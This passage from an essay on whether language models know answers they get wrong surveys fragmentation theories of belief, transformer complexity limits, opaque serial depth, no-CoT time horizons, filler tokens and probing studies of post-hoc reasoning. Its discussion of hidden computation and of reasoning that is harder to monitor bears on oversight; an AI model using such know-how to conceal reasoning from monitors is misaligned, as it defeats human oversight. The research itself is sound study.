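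In *Fragmentation, metalinguistic ignorance, and logical omniscience*, Bjerring and Tang accept this answer for the sake of argument and object that it doesn't go far enough. They use "fragment" for one of an agent's separate belief states, which we can think of as the contents of one row. Their central result is this:

If C follows from the premises Γ by the rules R, and an agent knows every premise in Γ and every rule in R within one fragment, then the agent knows C within that fragment.

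The proof is the same as the one for unlimited closure, with each step applied to the worlds that a single fragment leaves open. Dividing the mind into fragments therefore prevents omniscience between fragments but not within them.

Suppose the row for direct answers contains the single-digit products and the rules for carrying and adding. By this result, it also contains 11,217,852, so the model should have given the right answer.

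A defender could say that the model never has all these facts and rules in the same fragment. It might have 7 × 6 = 42 available when someone asks for 7 × 6 but not when someone asks for the long product. Bjerring and Tang call this extreme fragmentation and argue that it undermines even minimal rationality. Someone could know in one fragment that Rome is hot and that if Rome is hot it has many fountains, yet fail to conclude that it has many fountains because the rule of inference is in another fragment. Soysal, whom *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* quotes, adds that a chess player doesn't stop knowing the rules or the position while she looks for a move.

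Extreme fragmentation is less implausible for a language model than for a person. A model might well retrieve a single-digit product when asked only for that, but be unable to use it at the right point in a longer calculation. But a defender of fragmentation needs evidence about how the model calculates, because otherwise adding a new fragment each time the model makes a mistake only redescribes the mistake.

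Another defence is that a person can know a rule in general without recognising a particular case of it. Bjerring and Tang reply that this usually happens when the person doesn't grasp the form of the sentences involved. The people in their examples understand the premises, so it is unclear what would stop them from applying the rule.

Elga and Rayo appeal to what is salient, meaning what the agent is attending to. Someone can attend to "it is windy and rainy" as a whole without attending to "it is rainy", and then her probabilities don't have to respect the inference from the first to the second. Bjerring and Tang reply with a case in which every part is already salient. An agent infers "S₁ and S₂" from S₁ and S₂, and can then infer "S₂, and S₁ and S₂" from that sentence and S₂. The longer sentence seems to be salient too, since all its parts are, and in that case nothing seems to stop the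 chain of inferences from continuing.

### Limits on processing

A better reply keeps elicitation conditions but drops the assumption that each one comes with a fragment containing all its own consequences. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* does this with an imaginary machine that checks whether one formula follows from another. The machine applies a rule repeatedly to the first formula for a limited time, and if it reaches the second formula in that time, it reports that the second follows. It might have time to get from s₁ to s₂, and from s₂ to s₃, but not from s₁ to s₃. It can therefore recognise both short entailments and miss the long one without needing two belief states.

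The paper defines access in a way that fits such machines:

A system has access to information i in condition c for producing behaviour b if and only if, in c, it is disposed to make b depend on i.

b depends on i only if b would occur if i held and would not occur if i didn't. The condition c includes the system's available time and computing power. A language model's fixed number of layers similarly limits how much it can compute for a direct answer, and written reasoning relaxes that limit. The written-reasoning row also doesn't need to change under this definition, since c can include the opportunity to write.

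Taken literally, though, the definition has trouble with mathematics, because 3,847 × 2,916 couldn't have had a different product. The paper solves this by looking at facts that could have been different, such as whether the sum of the machine's current inputs is even. For multiplication, the user could have typed different factors, so a model that has access to the product should give the correct product as the factors change. One correct answer isn't enough to show that the model has access, because it could be memorised or lucky.

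A drawback of this reply is that it depends on facts about how a particular system works. The inventor of the paper's toy machines specifies their mechanisms, but finding out how a real mind or model works requires empirical study. The paper also doesn't offer a general rule for inferring what a system believes from what it can access.

Schwarz reaches a similar diagnosis by a different argument in *Logical omniscience*. He calls fragmentation a "crude simplification" because people can often combine two or three relevant facts but not seven or eight. If all the facts are in one fragment, a person should be able to combine all eight, and if each is in a different fragment, it is unclear how they combine any. The Qwen models that Yu tested have the same sort of gradual limit. They could follow short chains of sums directly but failed more often on longer ones.

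A defender could add rows for two facts, three facts and so on, but this would record where the agent starts to fail without explaining why. A limit on processing explains the failure better, because each extra fact adds to the work of combining them. Schwarz thinks the general problem is retrieving information in the format that a task requires. Converting the information may be too hard, or the agent's memory may be poorly organised for that task. He doubts that these failures must have a simple, general description.

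Schwarz doesn't conclude that people are ignorant in such cases. When he makes a chess move that lets his opponent checkmate him in two, he already knows how each piece can move. He says that someone who explains the mistake tells him nothing new, but helps him see what he knew all along. A capacity theorist could agree with all of this, so accepting that access is limited doesn't settle when to use the word "know".

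### From access to knowledge

One way to settle it is to say that an agent knows whatever is available to her in at least one condition. The philosopher David Lewis tentatively suggested a principle of this kind, that a person knows something if any compartment of her mind knows it. In the multiplication case, this implies that the model knew the product even when it answered at once, because the product appears in the table's row for written reasoning. The access view would then imply the same answer as the capacity view.

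Elga and Rayo reject the corresponding principle for belief. One reason, which Bjerring and Tang quote, is that it would make a person stuck on the "dreamt" puzzle confident both that the word has its usual spelling and that it doesn't. Elga and Rayo prefer to say that someone believes something if her table predicts enough of the behaviour ordinarily associated with the belief. By this standard, it is often unclear whether a model believes the answer to a reasoning-only item. For example, a model might correct a wrong total on an invoice whenever it has room to work, but accept the same total whenever it has to respond at once.

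But a researcher who wants to know whether a particular answer was a lie needs to know what the model had available when it gave that answer, not whether it knows the answer in all conditions. This fits the UK AI Security Institute's requirement that the belief be present where the lie is told. On the wider version, if the model was trying to answer correctly and reliably fails on such products when it answers at once, it didn't know the product in that condition, even though it succeeds after written reasoning.

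The strict version does not settle the same case. A model that gives a wrong direct answer may still have computed the correct product in its layers without that product reaching the output. To find out, a researcher would have to look inside the model, for instance with a probe (a small classifier trained to read information from the model's activations).

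## How much a model can work out without writing

To apply the access view, a researcher has to know which questions a model can answer directly. A capacity theorist also needs to know this if she limits knowledge to what a model can derive quickly. Theory rules out direct answers to some very long problems, but for questions of ordinary length, researchers can find out only by testing the model.

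### What a fixed number of layers rules out

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process all the tokens of a text in parallel, layer by layer. Complexity theorists study transformers by comparing them with circuits. A circuit is a network of simple gates, each of which turns some inputs into one output. Its size is its number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output, which is how many operations must happen one after another. A threshold gate checks whether at least (or at most) k of its inputs are 1. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that threshold circuits can solve when their depth stays fixed as the input gets longer and their size grows no faster than a polynomial in the input's length.

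Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved roughly the following:

If the numbers inside a transformer have O(log n) bits when the input has n tokens, then everything the transformer can compute in one forward pass is in TC⁰.

This limit holds because a longer input gives each layer more to do in parallel but doesn't add any layers. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the TC⁰ limit to transformers that use far more precise numbers than any practical model does. Li, Liu and colleagues proved a tighter limit for transformers that store each number in a fixed number of bits, in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024). These transformers can solve only problems in AC⁰, a smaller class whose circuits have AND, OR and NOT gates but no threshold gates.

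Suppose someone shuffles five cups n times and asks whether they are back in their original order. Complexity theorists widely conjecture that this problem is outside TC⁰. If they are right, a transformer that has to answer directly will get some of these questions wrong once n is large enough, however it was trained. If it can write down the order of the cups after every shuffle, it only has to work out one shuffle at a time. Li and colleagues trained transformers on several problems of this kind. The models needed many layers or failed altogether when they had to answer directly, but a few layers were enough when they could write out the steps.

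The number of written steps also matters. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), Merrill and Sabharwal show that for an input of n tokens, about log n steps add very little to what a transformer can compute. About n steps are enough to follow any process with a fixed number of possible states, such as the five cups. If the number of steps can grow as any polynomial in n, transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, the limit Aaronson suggested for knowledge. The proofs that written steps help assume an idealised form of attention (the operation by which a transformer combines information from different tokens) and a small change to the standard design. They show that suitable weights exist, but not that training would find them.

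Both limits on direct answers describe what happens as n grows. Merrill and Sabharwal say that their theorem doesn't stop a transformer from solving hard problems when the input is short. The theorem also doesn't cover a model that reads its own earlier output, such as one writing a product one digit at a time.

### Multiplication is not one of the excluded problems

Most of long multiplication can be done in parallel, even though people do it one step at a time. The 16 single-digit products in 3,847 × 2,916 don't depend on each other. Because threshold gates can count, a circuit can add up a whole column of products and resolve the carries in a fixed number of stages, however long the factors are. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) confirms that addition and multiplication are in TC⁰. The chains of sums that Yu gave to Qwen models are also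 in TC⁰, since a circuit can add all the terms at once instead of one after another.

The stricter limit for fixed precision excludes multiplication only when the numbers can be arbitrarily long. There are only 81 million pairs of four-digit factors, so a large enough circuit of small depth could store all the answers in a table. No theorem therefore explains why the model in the illustration got its direct answer wrong. It must have failed because of what it learned, or because a model of its size doesn't have room for a method that works.

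There is good evidence that training affects how much a model can work out without writing. Bai and colleagues' standard model never learned the middle digits of a product. They trained a second model on products with all the intermediate steps written out, then gradually removed those steps, and it ended up multiplying perfectly without writing any. They attribute the standard model's failure to the difficulty of learning that a digit in the middle of the product depends on digits far away in both factors.

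Larger models sometimes learn to multiply without this special training. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) asked models to multiply 1,000 pairs of four-digit numbers and answer immediately. Qwen3.5-397B got 90.6% right after seeing ten examples, so 3,847 × 2,916 is probably not a reasoning-only item for this model. But it scored almost zero on arithmetic expressions with five to seven nested operations, which a person with a calculator could work out in about a minute.

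### Opaque serial depth

It would be useful to have a number for how much step-by-step computation a particular model can do between one written token and the next. Counting layers is a natural start, but designs differ in what a layer does. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, propose a measure that doesn't depend on what counts as a layer. They first mark some points in the computation as interpretable, meaning that a person could read them. In an ordinary language model these are the tokens. They then define:

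Opaque serial depth is the largest depth needed to compute any interpretable point from earlier interpretable points. The depth needed for each point is the depth of the shallowest polynomial-size circuit that does this computation.

Each gate may combine only two numbers, so adding up 1,000 numbers takes ten levels of gates. Finding the shallowest possible circuit is usually hopeless, but any circuit that performs the computation gives an upper bound on the minimum depth. For Gemma 3 1B, a small model from Google, the bound is 4,370 + 8 × log₂ T, where T is the length of the text in tokens. At the model's maximum length, this comes to 4,490. For the largest Gemma 3 model, it is 11,662.

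Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, adapt the measure with a more specific rule for which points count as interpretable. Under this rule, ordinary text tokens count even if later training has made a model's written reasoning hard to read. They find that the resulting depth closely follows the number of layers in most open models and has grown slowly in recent years. Redwood Research, where they work, gives an approximate formula for standard transformers:

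depth ≈ layers × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ T⌉ + 17)

Here d is the length of the list of numbers for each token, and the brackets mean rounding up. A model with 80 layers and lists of 8,192 numbers, processing a text of 32,768 tokens, has a depth of about 80 × (52 + 15 + 17) = 6,720. Doubling the length of the text adds only 80 to the depth, while doubling the number of layers doubles it.

A depth of 6,720 doesn't mean that the model can take 6,720 steps of reasoning, because most of those operations are parts of long sums, and a single useful inference may take several layers. The measure also doesn't reflect what a model has learned. Bai and colleagues' training would not change a model's depth, but it made the difference between failing at multiplication and doing it perfectly. Opaque serial depth is better suited to comparing designs. Some experimental models feed their final activations back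 in as input instead of writing a token, and each such round adds another full pass to the depth. The absence of written reasoning would be little evidence of how long such a model had worked on an answer.

### Measuring direct answers in human time

In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould, Woodruff and many co-authors measured what models can do without written reasoning, and expressed the result in terms of how long people take to do the same work. They tested 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 sets of questions about subjects including mathematics, coding and general knowledge. To stop the models from reasoning in writing, they wrote a separate prompt for each set and restricted the form of the answers.

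They estimated how long each question takes a person who has a calculator, pencil and paper but no help from a language model. For some sets they had recorded times, and for others they ran small trials. For the rest they relied on estimates from another model, Claude Opus 4.7, after showing it examples of human times. They then fitted a logistic curve to each model's results, which can be written as:

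P(correct) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

In this formula, t is the time a person takes to answer a question, b controls how steeply accuracy falls as questions get longer, and h is the no-CoT time horizon, the question length at which the model is right half the time. If h is three minutes and b is 1, the curve predicts 75% accuracy on one-minute questions and 25% on nine-minute ones.

GPT-5.5 had the longest horizon, at about three minutes. Across the series of models, the horizon doubled every 373 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 167 to 691 days. Over two years, that range covers anything from a doubling to a twentyfold increase. The trend stayed roughly the same when Ward and colleagues dropped any single model or used only questions with measured human times. On software tasks where models may reason in writing, the horizon doubled about twice as fast, every 182 days. Ward and colleagues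 say the two trends separated after GPT-4 because most of the progress since then has come from written reasoning.

Ward and colleagues also measured each question's difficulty by having an older reasoning model, o3-mini, try it eight times and taking the length of its shortest successful reasoning. On this scale, GPT-5.5's horizon is about 1,500 tokens. GPT-5.5 may not perform the equivalent of 1,500 tokens of reasoning inside its layers, because it may use a shorter method or remember something that o3-mini had to work out. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that some of their questions test recall.

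In December 2025 Greenblatt had estimated a horizon of about 3.5 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, using only mathematics problems. By both estimates, leading models can directly answer about half of the questions that take a person a few minutes. The estimates don't show that Opus 4.5 is better than GPT-5.5 at answering directly, because the questions and the human times were different. Both are likely underestimates, since models that normally reason in writing may perform below their ability when made to answer in an unfamiliar format.

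### Combining facts

Questions that combine facts are a useful contrast to arithmetic because a researcher can test each fact separately. Answering "What is the last letter of the name of the capital of Haryana?" takes two steps, first identifying the Indian state's capital as Chandigarh and then identifying the last letter of "Chandigarh" as "h". A model might know both facts and still get the question wrong.

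A right answer doesn't prove that the model combined facts. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model could get this right because "Scarlett Johansson" and "United States" often appear together, or because the United States is a good guess. They therefore excluded questions where the name in the question and the answer might have appeared together in the training text.

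*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports an experiment that trained models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts. The models failed to combine two invented facts without writing out the steps, but they could combine an invented fact with a real one they had learned in the ordinary way. So a model can have two premises available without having an immediate consequence of them available. Bjerring and Tang thought this kind of failure would undermine even minimal rationality, but it seems quite common in language models. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) surveys other experiments and describes a persistent gap between recalling facts and combining them, which varies a lot with the subject and the set-up.

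The number of steps that depend on one another is a poor guide to which combinations are hard. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) asked DeepSeek V3 for the last letters of names like Chandigarh, and for sums such as the atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon (74 + 6 = 80). The letter question is more serial, because the model has to find the city before the letter, whereas it can look up both atomic numbers at once. But answering directly, DeepSeek V3 got 61% of the letter questions right and only 21% of the sums.

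### Filler tokens and repeated questions

An experimenter can give a model more room to compute without letting it reason in writing. One way is to put filler tokens, such as a row of dots or the numbers from 1 to 100, between the question and the answer. Another is to repeat the question, which may help because the model can use the whole question when it processes the start of the second copy. Greenblatt found that some recent models benefit from both methods without special training. Brauer and colleagues report that in his tests, adding 300 counting tokens raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 18% to 34% on questions that combine three facts.

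Brauer and colleagues found similar gains in two open models:

| Model and task | No filler | With filler |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3, a recalled number plus a given one | 54% | 72% |
| DeepSeek V3, sum of two recalled numbers | 21.1% | 24.1% |
| Kimi K2, sum of two recalled numbers | 27.3% | 35.6% |
| DeepSeek V3, chain of equations | 31.1% | 61.0% |
| Kimi K2, chain of equations | 18.4% | 36.4% |

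A row of dots contains no information about the question, but the model runs each dot through all its layers and can use the question and the earlier dots as it does so. The dots let the model do more computation in parallel but not more steps in sequence, because information from a late layer at one dot can't reach an early layer at the next unless the model writes it down. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) proves that transformers with a polynomial number of filler tokens can solve exactly the problems in TC⁰. Filler should therefore not help with the five cups when n is very large, but it can help with problems that break into many independent parts. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), transformers learned to solve some problems of that kind perfectly with filler and couldn't solve them without it.

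Extra computation may not explain every gain from filler. Baherwani and colleagues tested 13 recent models and found improvements of up to 13 percentage points, but the best filler depended on the model, the task and the number of examples in the prompt. In one multiplication experiment, filler still helped when the researchers blocked the filler tokens' access to the question, so the model can't have used those tokens to compute the product. Lists of animals or fruits lowered Qwen3.5-397B's multiplication score from about 90% to almost zero, mostly because the model wrote at length instead of giving short answers. Testing only those fillers could have wrongly suggested that the model couldn't multiply.

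On the access view, adding 100 dots as filler creates a new elicitation condition, but the model is still answering directly, because dots are not reasoning. Roughly 30% of the equation problems would therefore look like reasoning-only items for DeepSeek V3 in a test without filler but not in a test with filler, provided that the model can solve them in writing.

### Why a horizon can't classify a single question

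A model with a three-minute horizon might get every three-minute question right on half of its attempts, or it might get half of those questions right every time and the other half never. The fitted curve would be the same in both cases, but only the second case cleanly separates the questions the model can answer directly from those it can't.

The time a person needs is also only a rough guide to how hard a question is for a model. Anyone with a calculator can find 3,847 × 2,916 in about ten seconds, so it counts as very easy on Ward and colleagues' scale. A curve with a three-minute horizon predicts that a model will nearly always get such questions right, but a model may be much worse at multiplying long numbers than at other ten-second questions, such as recalling a date.

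Even accuracy on a single kind of question can hide changes in which questions the model gets right. Filler raised DeepSeek V3's score on sums of two recalled numbers by only about three points, but Brauer and colleagues found that it turned about 9% of the answers from wrong to right, so some others must have gone from right to wrong.

To find out whether a model can answer a particular question directly, a researcher has to ask it that question several times. She should use the same format as in her main experiment and, if she wants to know what the model could have done, also try filler and repetition. She has to do this again for each new model. Ward and colleagues' results end with GPT-5.5, and OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra. Redwood Research suggests that greater depth may partly explain why Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of earlier models, though it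 says the cause is unclear. If Astra has a deeper design, it may be able to answer more questions directly than the trend from earlier models would predict.

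## Whether the answer is inside the model before it reasons in writing

Asking a model a question several times shows how often it can answer directly. It doesn't show whether the model had computed the correct answer internally when it gave a wrong one, which is what matters on the strict access view. Researchers mostly use probes to investigate this.

### How a probe works and how it can mislead

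Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model has worked out that A is 6 by the time it has read "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3". She runs thousands of similar problems through the model and saves its activations at one layer and one token. A linear probe, the simplest common kind, has a list of weights w_k and a constant b_k for each digit k. If h is the list of activations, then:

score of digit k = w_k · h + b_k

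The probe picks the digit with the highest score. Training adjusts the probe's weights so that it picks the right digit as often as possible, and the researcher then tests it on new problems. If it still picks the right digit nearly every time, the activations at that point contain enough information to determine the answer.

If a probe can read the answer from a model's activations, that may not show that the model computed it, because the question also contains enough information to determine the answer. The probe could find the numbers from the question in the activations and do the arithmetic itself. Even a linear probe can add two numbers, x and y, when the activations represent them but not their sum. It can do this by giving each digit k the score 2k(x + y) − k². With x = 2 and y = 3, the digits 4, 5 and 6 score 24, 25 and 24, so the probe picks 5 even though the model hasn't added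 the numbers.

A probe can also find information that the model doesn't use. For example, a probe on the first component of Stalnaker's odd-or-even machine would work perfectly. Researchers test whether a model uses the information a probe finds by changing the activations and checking whether the output changes.

A probe that fails is not conclusive either, since the model may store the answer in a form that this kind of probe can't read. It also matters whether the researcher trained the probe to predict the correct answer or the answer that the model will eventually give, which may be wrong.

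### Chains of equations

Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, looked for when a model's answer first appears in its activations. They wrote short systems of equations at five levels of complexity, with single-digit values and a mix of addition and subtraction, and varied the letters and numbers. They trained a separate linear probe for each variable, layer and token position on 10,000 problems and tested it on 2,000 others. The test problems shared no equations with the training problems, so a probe couldn't succeed by memorising sums.

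Each prompt included three worked examples showing the model how to write out its steps. For "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?", the model copies the equations, writes B = 5, substitutes it to get A = 1 + 5, and finishes with A = 6. The table gives the accuracy of the best probe for the final answer in Qwen2.5-7B, first while the model was reading the question and then while it was writing.

| Level | Example | Calculations needed | Before reasoning | During reasoning |
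|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A = 1 + B, B = 2; A = ? | 1 | 35.8% | 100% |
| 2 | A = 2 + 3, B = 1 + A; B = ? | 2 | 21.6% | 94.7% |
| 3 | A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ? | 2 | 17.9% | 97.4% |
| 4 | As level 3, with an unneeded C = 4 + 5 | 2 | 17.2% | 100% |
| 5 | A = 1 + B, B = 2 + C, C = 1 + 2; A = ? | 3 | 18.1% | 100% |

Other tables in the paper also give 100% during reasoning for levels 2 and 3. Each value usually became readable a few tokens before the model wrote it. At level 5, the probes passed 90% accuracy for C first, then B, then A, which is the order in which the model worked them out.

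The 17.9% accuracy is above the 10% expected from random guessing among ten digits, probably because some probes predicted the same digit every time and that digit was the answer to about 18% of the test problems. Kudo and colleagues tested nine models at level 3, and for five of them the best accuracy before reasoning was exactly 17.8%. Such a match would be unlikely if the probes were detecting information about the answer in each model. A single probe that always predicted that digit would be enough to produce the published figure, which is the best result over all layers and positions. If this explanation is right, Qwen2.5-7B's activations contained almost nothing that a linear probe could use to find the final answer before the model started writing.

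By contrast, at level 3 the probes read the intermediate value B before the models reasoned in writing with 50.5% accuracy in Qwen2.5-7B and 67.4% in Qwen2.5-32B, far above any plausible guessing rate. To find out whether the models used this early information, Kudo and colleagues used activation patching. They ran a model on one problem and saved its activations, then ran it on a second problem and replaced some of the activations with the saved ones. If the output changes to the first problem's answer, the replaced activations affect the output.

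In Qwen2.5-7B, replacing activations in the written reasoning often changed the final answer, but replacing those in the question had little effect. When the model was about to write B's value, it relied on the copy of "B = 2 + 3" in its own reasoning and hardly at all on the original in the question, where the probes had found partial information. Once it had written B = 5, it used that result and apparently didn't add 2 and 3 again. Some models from other families relied slightly on the question when they wrote B.

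These experiments show what a model relies on after it has begun to write. The researchers fixed the text up to the token they were testing, so when they replaced activations in the question, the second problem's equations were still in the model's written reasoning. A model might have had an early value for B but not used it because the copy of the equation in its reasoning was closer to the token being tested. The patching results are therefore good evidence that the written steps help produce the answer, but weaker evidence that the model had computed nothing before it wrote them.

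### Answers that a model settles on before reasoning

Other probing experiments seem to show the opposite. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested five small models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families on questions with two possible answers. The models had to say whether a sentence contained an anachronism (such as a man speaking into his iPhone during the bombardment of Iwo Jima), whether a conclusion followed from some premises, whether an action was socially acceptable, and whether a sentence about sport was plausible.

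The prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and the probe read the activations at that last colon, before the model had written anything. Cox and colleagues averaged the activations for questions that the model went on to answer "yes", did the same for "no", and subtracted one average from the other to get a direction. They scored a new question by how closely its activations pointed in that direction. They measured success by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen "yes" question scores higher than a randomly chosen "no" question. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. The probes scored above 0.9 on most tasks and above 0.98 for every model on anachronisms and social judgements.

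Cox and colleagues then added a multiple of the probe's direction to the activations while the model was writing, a technique called steering. This often reversed the model's answer. In one example, the unsteered model correctly rejected a sentence about the footballer Lionel Messi. When steered towards "yes", it wrote that Messi is a basketball player and accepted the sentence. In other cases, the model wrote correct premises and then drew the opposite conclusion.

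A large enough push in any direction can damage a model's reasoning, and a model that guesses between two answers will reverse about half of them. Cox and colleagues therefore compared steering along the probe's direction with equally large pushes in random directions at right angles to it. The probe's direction reversed more answers in every case, and the gap was widest in the larger models. But they steered the model at every token it wrote, including the final answer, so some of the effect may come from pushing the model directly towards the word "yes" or "no". For this reason, they don't claim to have edited a decision that the model made before reasoning.

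A simpler test avoids this problem. For each model and task, Cox and colleagues took 50 questions that the model had answered correctly and replaced its reasoning with an ellipsis. In 18 of the 20 model-task combinations, the model changed at most 20% of its answers, so it usually didn't need the reasoning. Written reasoning could still change the answers, though. When the researchers replaced the original reasoning with a similar passage that implied the wrong answer, every model changed more than half of its answers on the anachronisms task.

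Their probes predict what the model will say, whether or not it is true. On anachronisms, the probe for Qwen2.5-7B had an AUC of 1.000, but the model was right only 87% of the time after reasoning, so the probe was presumably predicting wrong answers about as well as right ones. When a model has settled on a wrong answer, a probe like this provides no evidence that the model also has the right one. The probe's result may even suggest that the mistake is honest, since the model is about to state the only answer anyone has found in it.

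*Reasoning Theater*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, tested two larger models trained to reason at length, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. It used two sets of multiple-choice questions: MMLU-Redux, which has many recall questions, and the harder GPQA-Diamond. The researchers estimated the model's final answer at many points in its reasoning in three ways: they trained probes on its activations, interrupted it and made it answer immediately, and had another language model predict its answer from the reasoning so far.

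On the easier questions, the probes and the interruptions often gave the final answer from the start, while the model reading the text took longer to identify it. On one history question, the probe was confident of the correct answer before the prompt ended, yet the reasoning model then wrote that it had to recall the term and went through the options several times. On the harder questions, all three methods started with low accuracy and improved together. Letting DeepSeek-R1 stop once the probe was 95% confident saved 68% of its tokens on MMLU-Redux but only 33% on GPQA-Diamond, with little or no loss of accuracy on either.

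### How far the type of question explains the difference

The obvious explanation is that a model can recall a fact or judge a sentence about football before it writes anything, but has to work through a chain of equations. Kudo and colleagues suggest this when discussing an earlier version of Cox's experiments. Cox used the same models and the same kind of probe for all four tasks, so the results allow a rough test of this explanation. The table averages the published figures over the five models.

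| Task | Correct directly | Correct with reasoning | AUC before reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social judgements | 85.8% | 85.6% | 0.996 |
| Anachronisms | 78.4% | 79.6% | 0.996 |
| Plausibility of sentences about sport | 72.2% | 81.5% | 0.910 |
| Logical deduction | 68.6% | 78.2% | 0.748 |

The probes worked almost perfectly on the two tasks where reasoning hardly helped. They worked worst on logical deduction, where the model has to combine premises, such as statements about the order of three books on a shelf. Cox and colleagues conclude that on this task the models compute the answer while they write.

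But the benefit of reasoning doesn't fully explain how well the probes did. Reasoning helped about as much on sport as on logical deduction, yet the probes did much better on sport. Within logical deduction, Gemma 2 9B gained the most from reasoning, 24 percentage points, and also had the highest probe AUC, 0.878. Gemma 2 2B had the lowest, 0.688, and was right only 62% of the time with or without reasoning. Many of its answers may therefore have been close to guesses, which a probe can't predict before the model makes them.

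Goodfire's comparison is in some ways better because it varies the questions while keeping the model the same. Goodfire also found that, on the same MMLU-Redux questions, larger models reached their final answer earlier in their reasoning than smaller ones. The timing therefore depends on how hard the question is for the particular model, and the type of question is a rough guide to that. Most of the early answers in these experiments probably belong to questions that the models could have answered directly, so they provide little evidence about reasoning-only items.

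The studies also used different kinds of probes. Goodfire's probes combined activations from many tokens and predicted the final answer on MMLU-Redux with 88% accuracy, averaged over all points in the reasoning. Linear probes that read one token at a time never did better than 32%, and guessing would give 25%. Kudo's probes also read one token at a time, so an answer spread over several tokens could have looked the same as no answer. But Cox's probes worked well despite reading only a single token, so the number of tokens read can't fully explain why the studies' results differ.

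A question can also appear to be reasoning-only because of the prompt. On anachronisms, Qwen2.5-7B was right 75% of the time when it had to answer directly and 87% of the time with reasoning, which suggests that at least 12% of the questions were reasoning-only. Yet the probe could predict nearly all of the model's final answers before it wrote anything, and replacing the reasoning with an ellipsis changed only 6% of its correct answers. The direct-answer test used different instructions and worked examples without reasoning, while the ellipsis test kept the original examples. Some questions that the model got wrong when answering directly may therefore have needed a better prompt rather than reasoning.

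### Calculations that a model puts off

A more basic problem with using any of these results to judge a direct answer is that, in most of the experiments, the model was about to reason in writing. A model that will write B = 5 a moment later doesn't need to work out A while reading the question. Its activations might lack the answer because it couldn't compute it yet, or because it could have but left the calculation for the written reasoning.

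Results on Kudo's level 1 problems suggest that models often delay a calculation until they reason in writing. These problems take one single-digit calculation, such as 1 + 2, which a model like Qwen2.5-7B can surely do immediately. Yet the probes found the answer before the written reasoning began only 35.8% of the time.

An appendix to the paper has more direct evidence. Kudo and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B level 3 problems with examples in three formats. The first format spelled out every step, and the second gave only the values of B and A. The third gave only the value of A, so the model had to answer directly.

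| What the model writes | Correct answers | Probe accuracy for A before writing | Probe accuracy for A while writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the steps | 100% | 17.9% | 97.4% |
| B = 5, A = 6 | 99.5% | 34.8% | 99.7% |
| A = 6 | 77.8% | 40.8% | 80.7% |

The model got all the level 3 problems right with full reasoning and could answer about 78% of them directly, so only about 22% were reasoning-only items. So the probes' failure to find the answer before full reasoning doesn't mean the model couldn't compute it without writing.

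The less the model was going to write, the more of the answer the probes found beforehand. We would expect this if a model computes more in advance when it can't do so later. Kudo and colleagues instead emphasise that the probes never reached 90% accuracy in the direct format, and suggest that when a model can't solve a problem, its activations may contain no answer for a linear probe to read. The two ideas are compatible, but the appendix covers one model and one level, and the examples in the three prompts may have affected the model in other ways.

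Even in the direct format, the model seems to finish the calculation very late. The probes found A in the question only 40.8% of the time, but the model then gave the right answer 77.8% of the time. Before it wrote the digit, it had to write "A" and "=", each of which gave it another forward pass. Probing only the question would have missed many answers the model was about to work out.

Yu had already probed a model under these conditions in 2024. His prompts ended with "A=", and he read the activations of Qwen2.5-72B at that last token, just before it had to give the value. In the later layers, his probes could find the final answer and the starting value, but hardly any of the results in between. He inferred that the model may have guessed the answer from experience rather than calculating it step by step.

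The missing intermediate results don't prove this, because a model can add all the terms of a chain at once. In one of Yu's chains, for example, it could get 9 from 8 − 5 + 2 + 5 − 1 without computing the values in between. But whatever method the model used was fragile. When Yu listed the same equations in reverse order, the model's accuracy on five-step chains fell from 65% to 15%.

Yu also tested a Mistral model that other researchers had trained to do its steps internally. In this model, the intermediate results did appear in successively later layers. On five-step problems it ran out of layers before reaching the end, and it answered only 5% of them correctly. When a model like this gets a five-step problem wrong, its activations may contain the first few results but no final answer. On the strict access view, such a model doesn't know the answer when it responds.

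Goodfire interrupted models at the start of their reasoning and made them answer, which removed any reason to wait, but their accuracy on GPQA-Diamond was still low. With the simple equations, models often postponed calculations they could have finished at once. Goodfire's result suggests that they mostly weren't doing this on the harder GPQA-Diamond questions.

### Correct digits behind wrong sums

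None of these experiments specifically examines what is inside a model when its direct answer is wrong. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, come closest. They asked Gemma 2 2B to add pairs of three-digit numbers, such as 652 + 185, without writing any steps. From its responses they assembled 800 problems, half of which it had got wrong. They then trained probes on the activations at the equals sign, immediately before the answer. One set of probes predicted the first digit the model would write, and another predicted the first digit of the correct sum.

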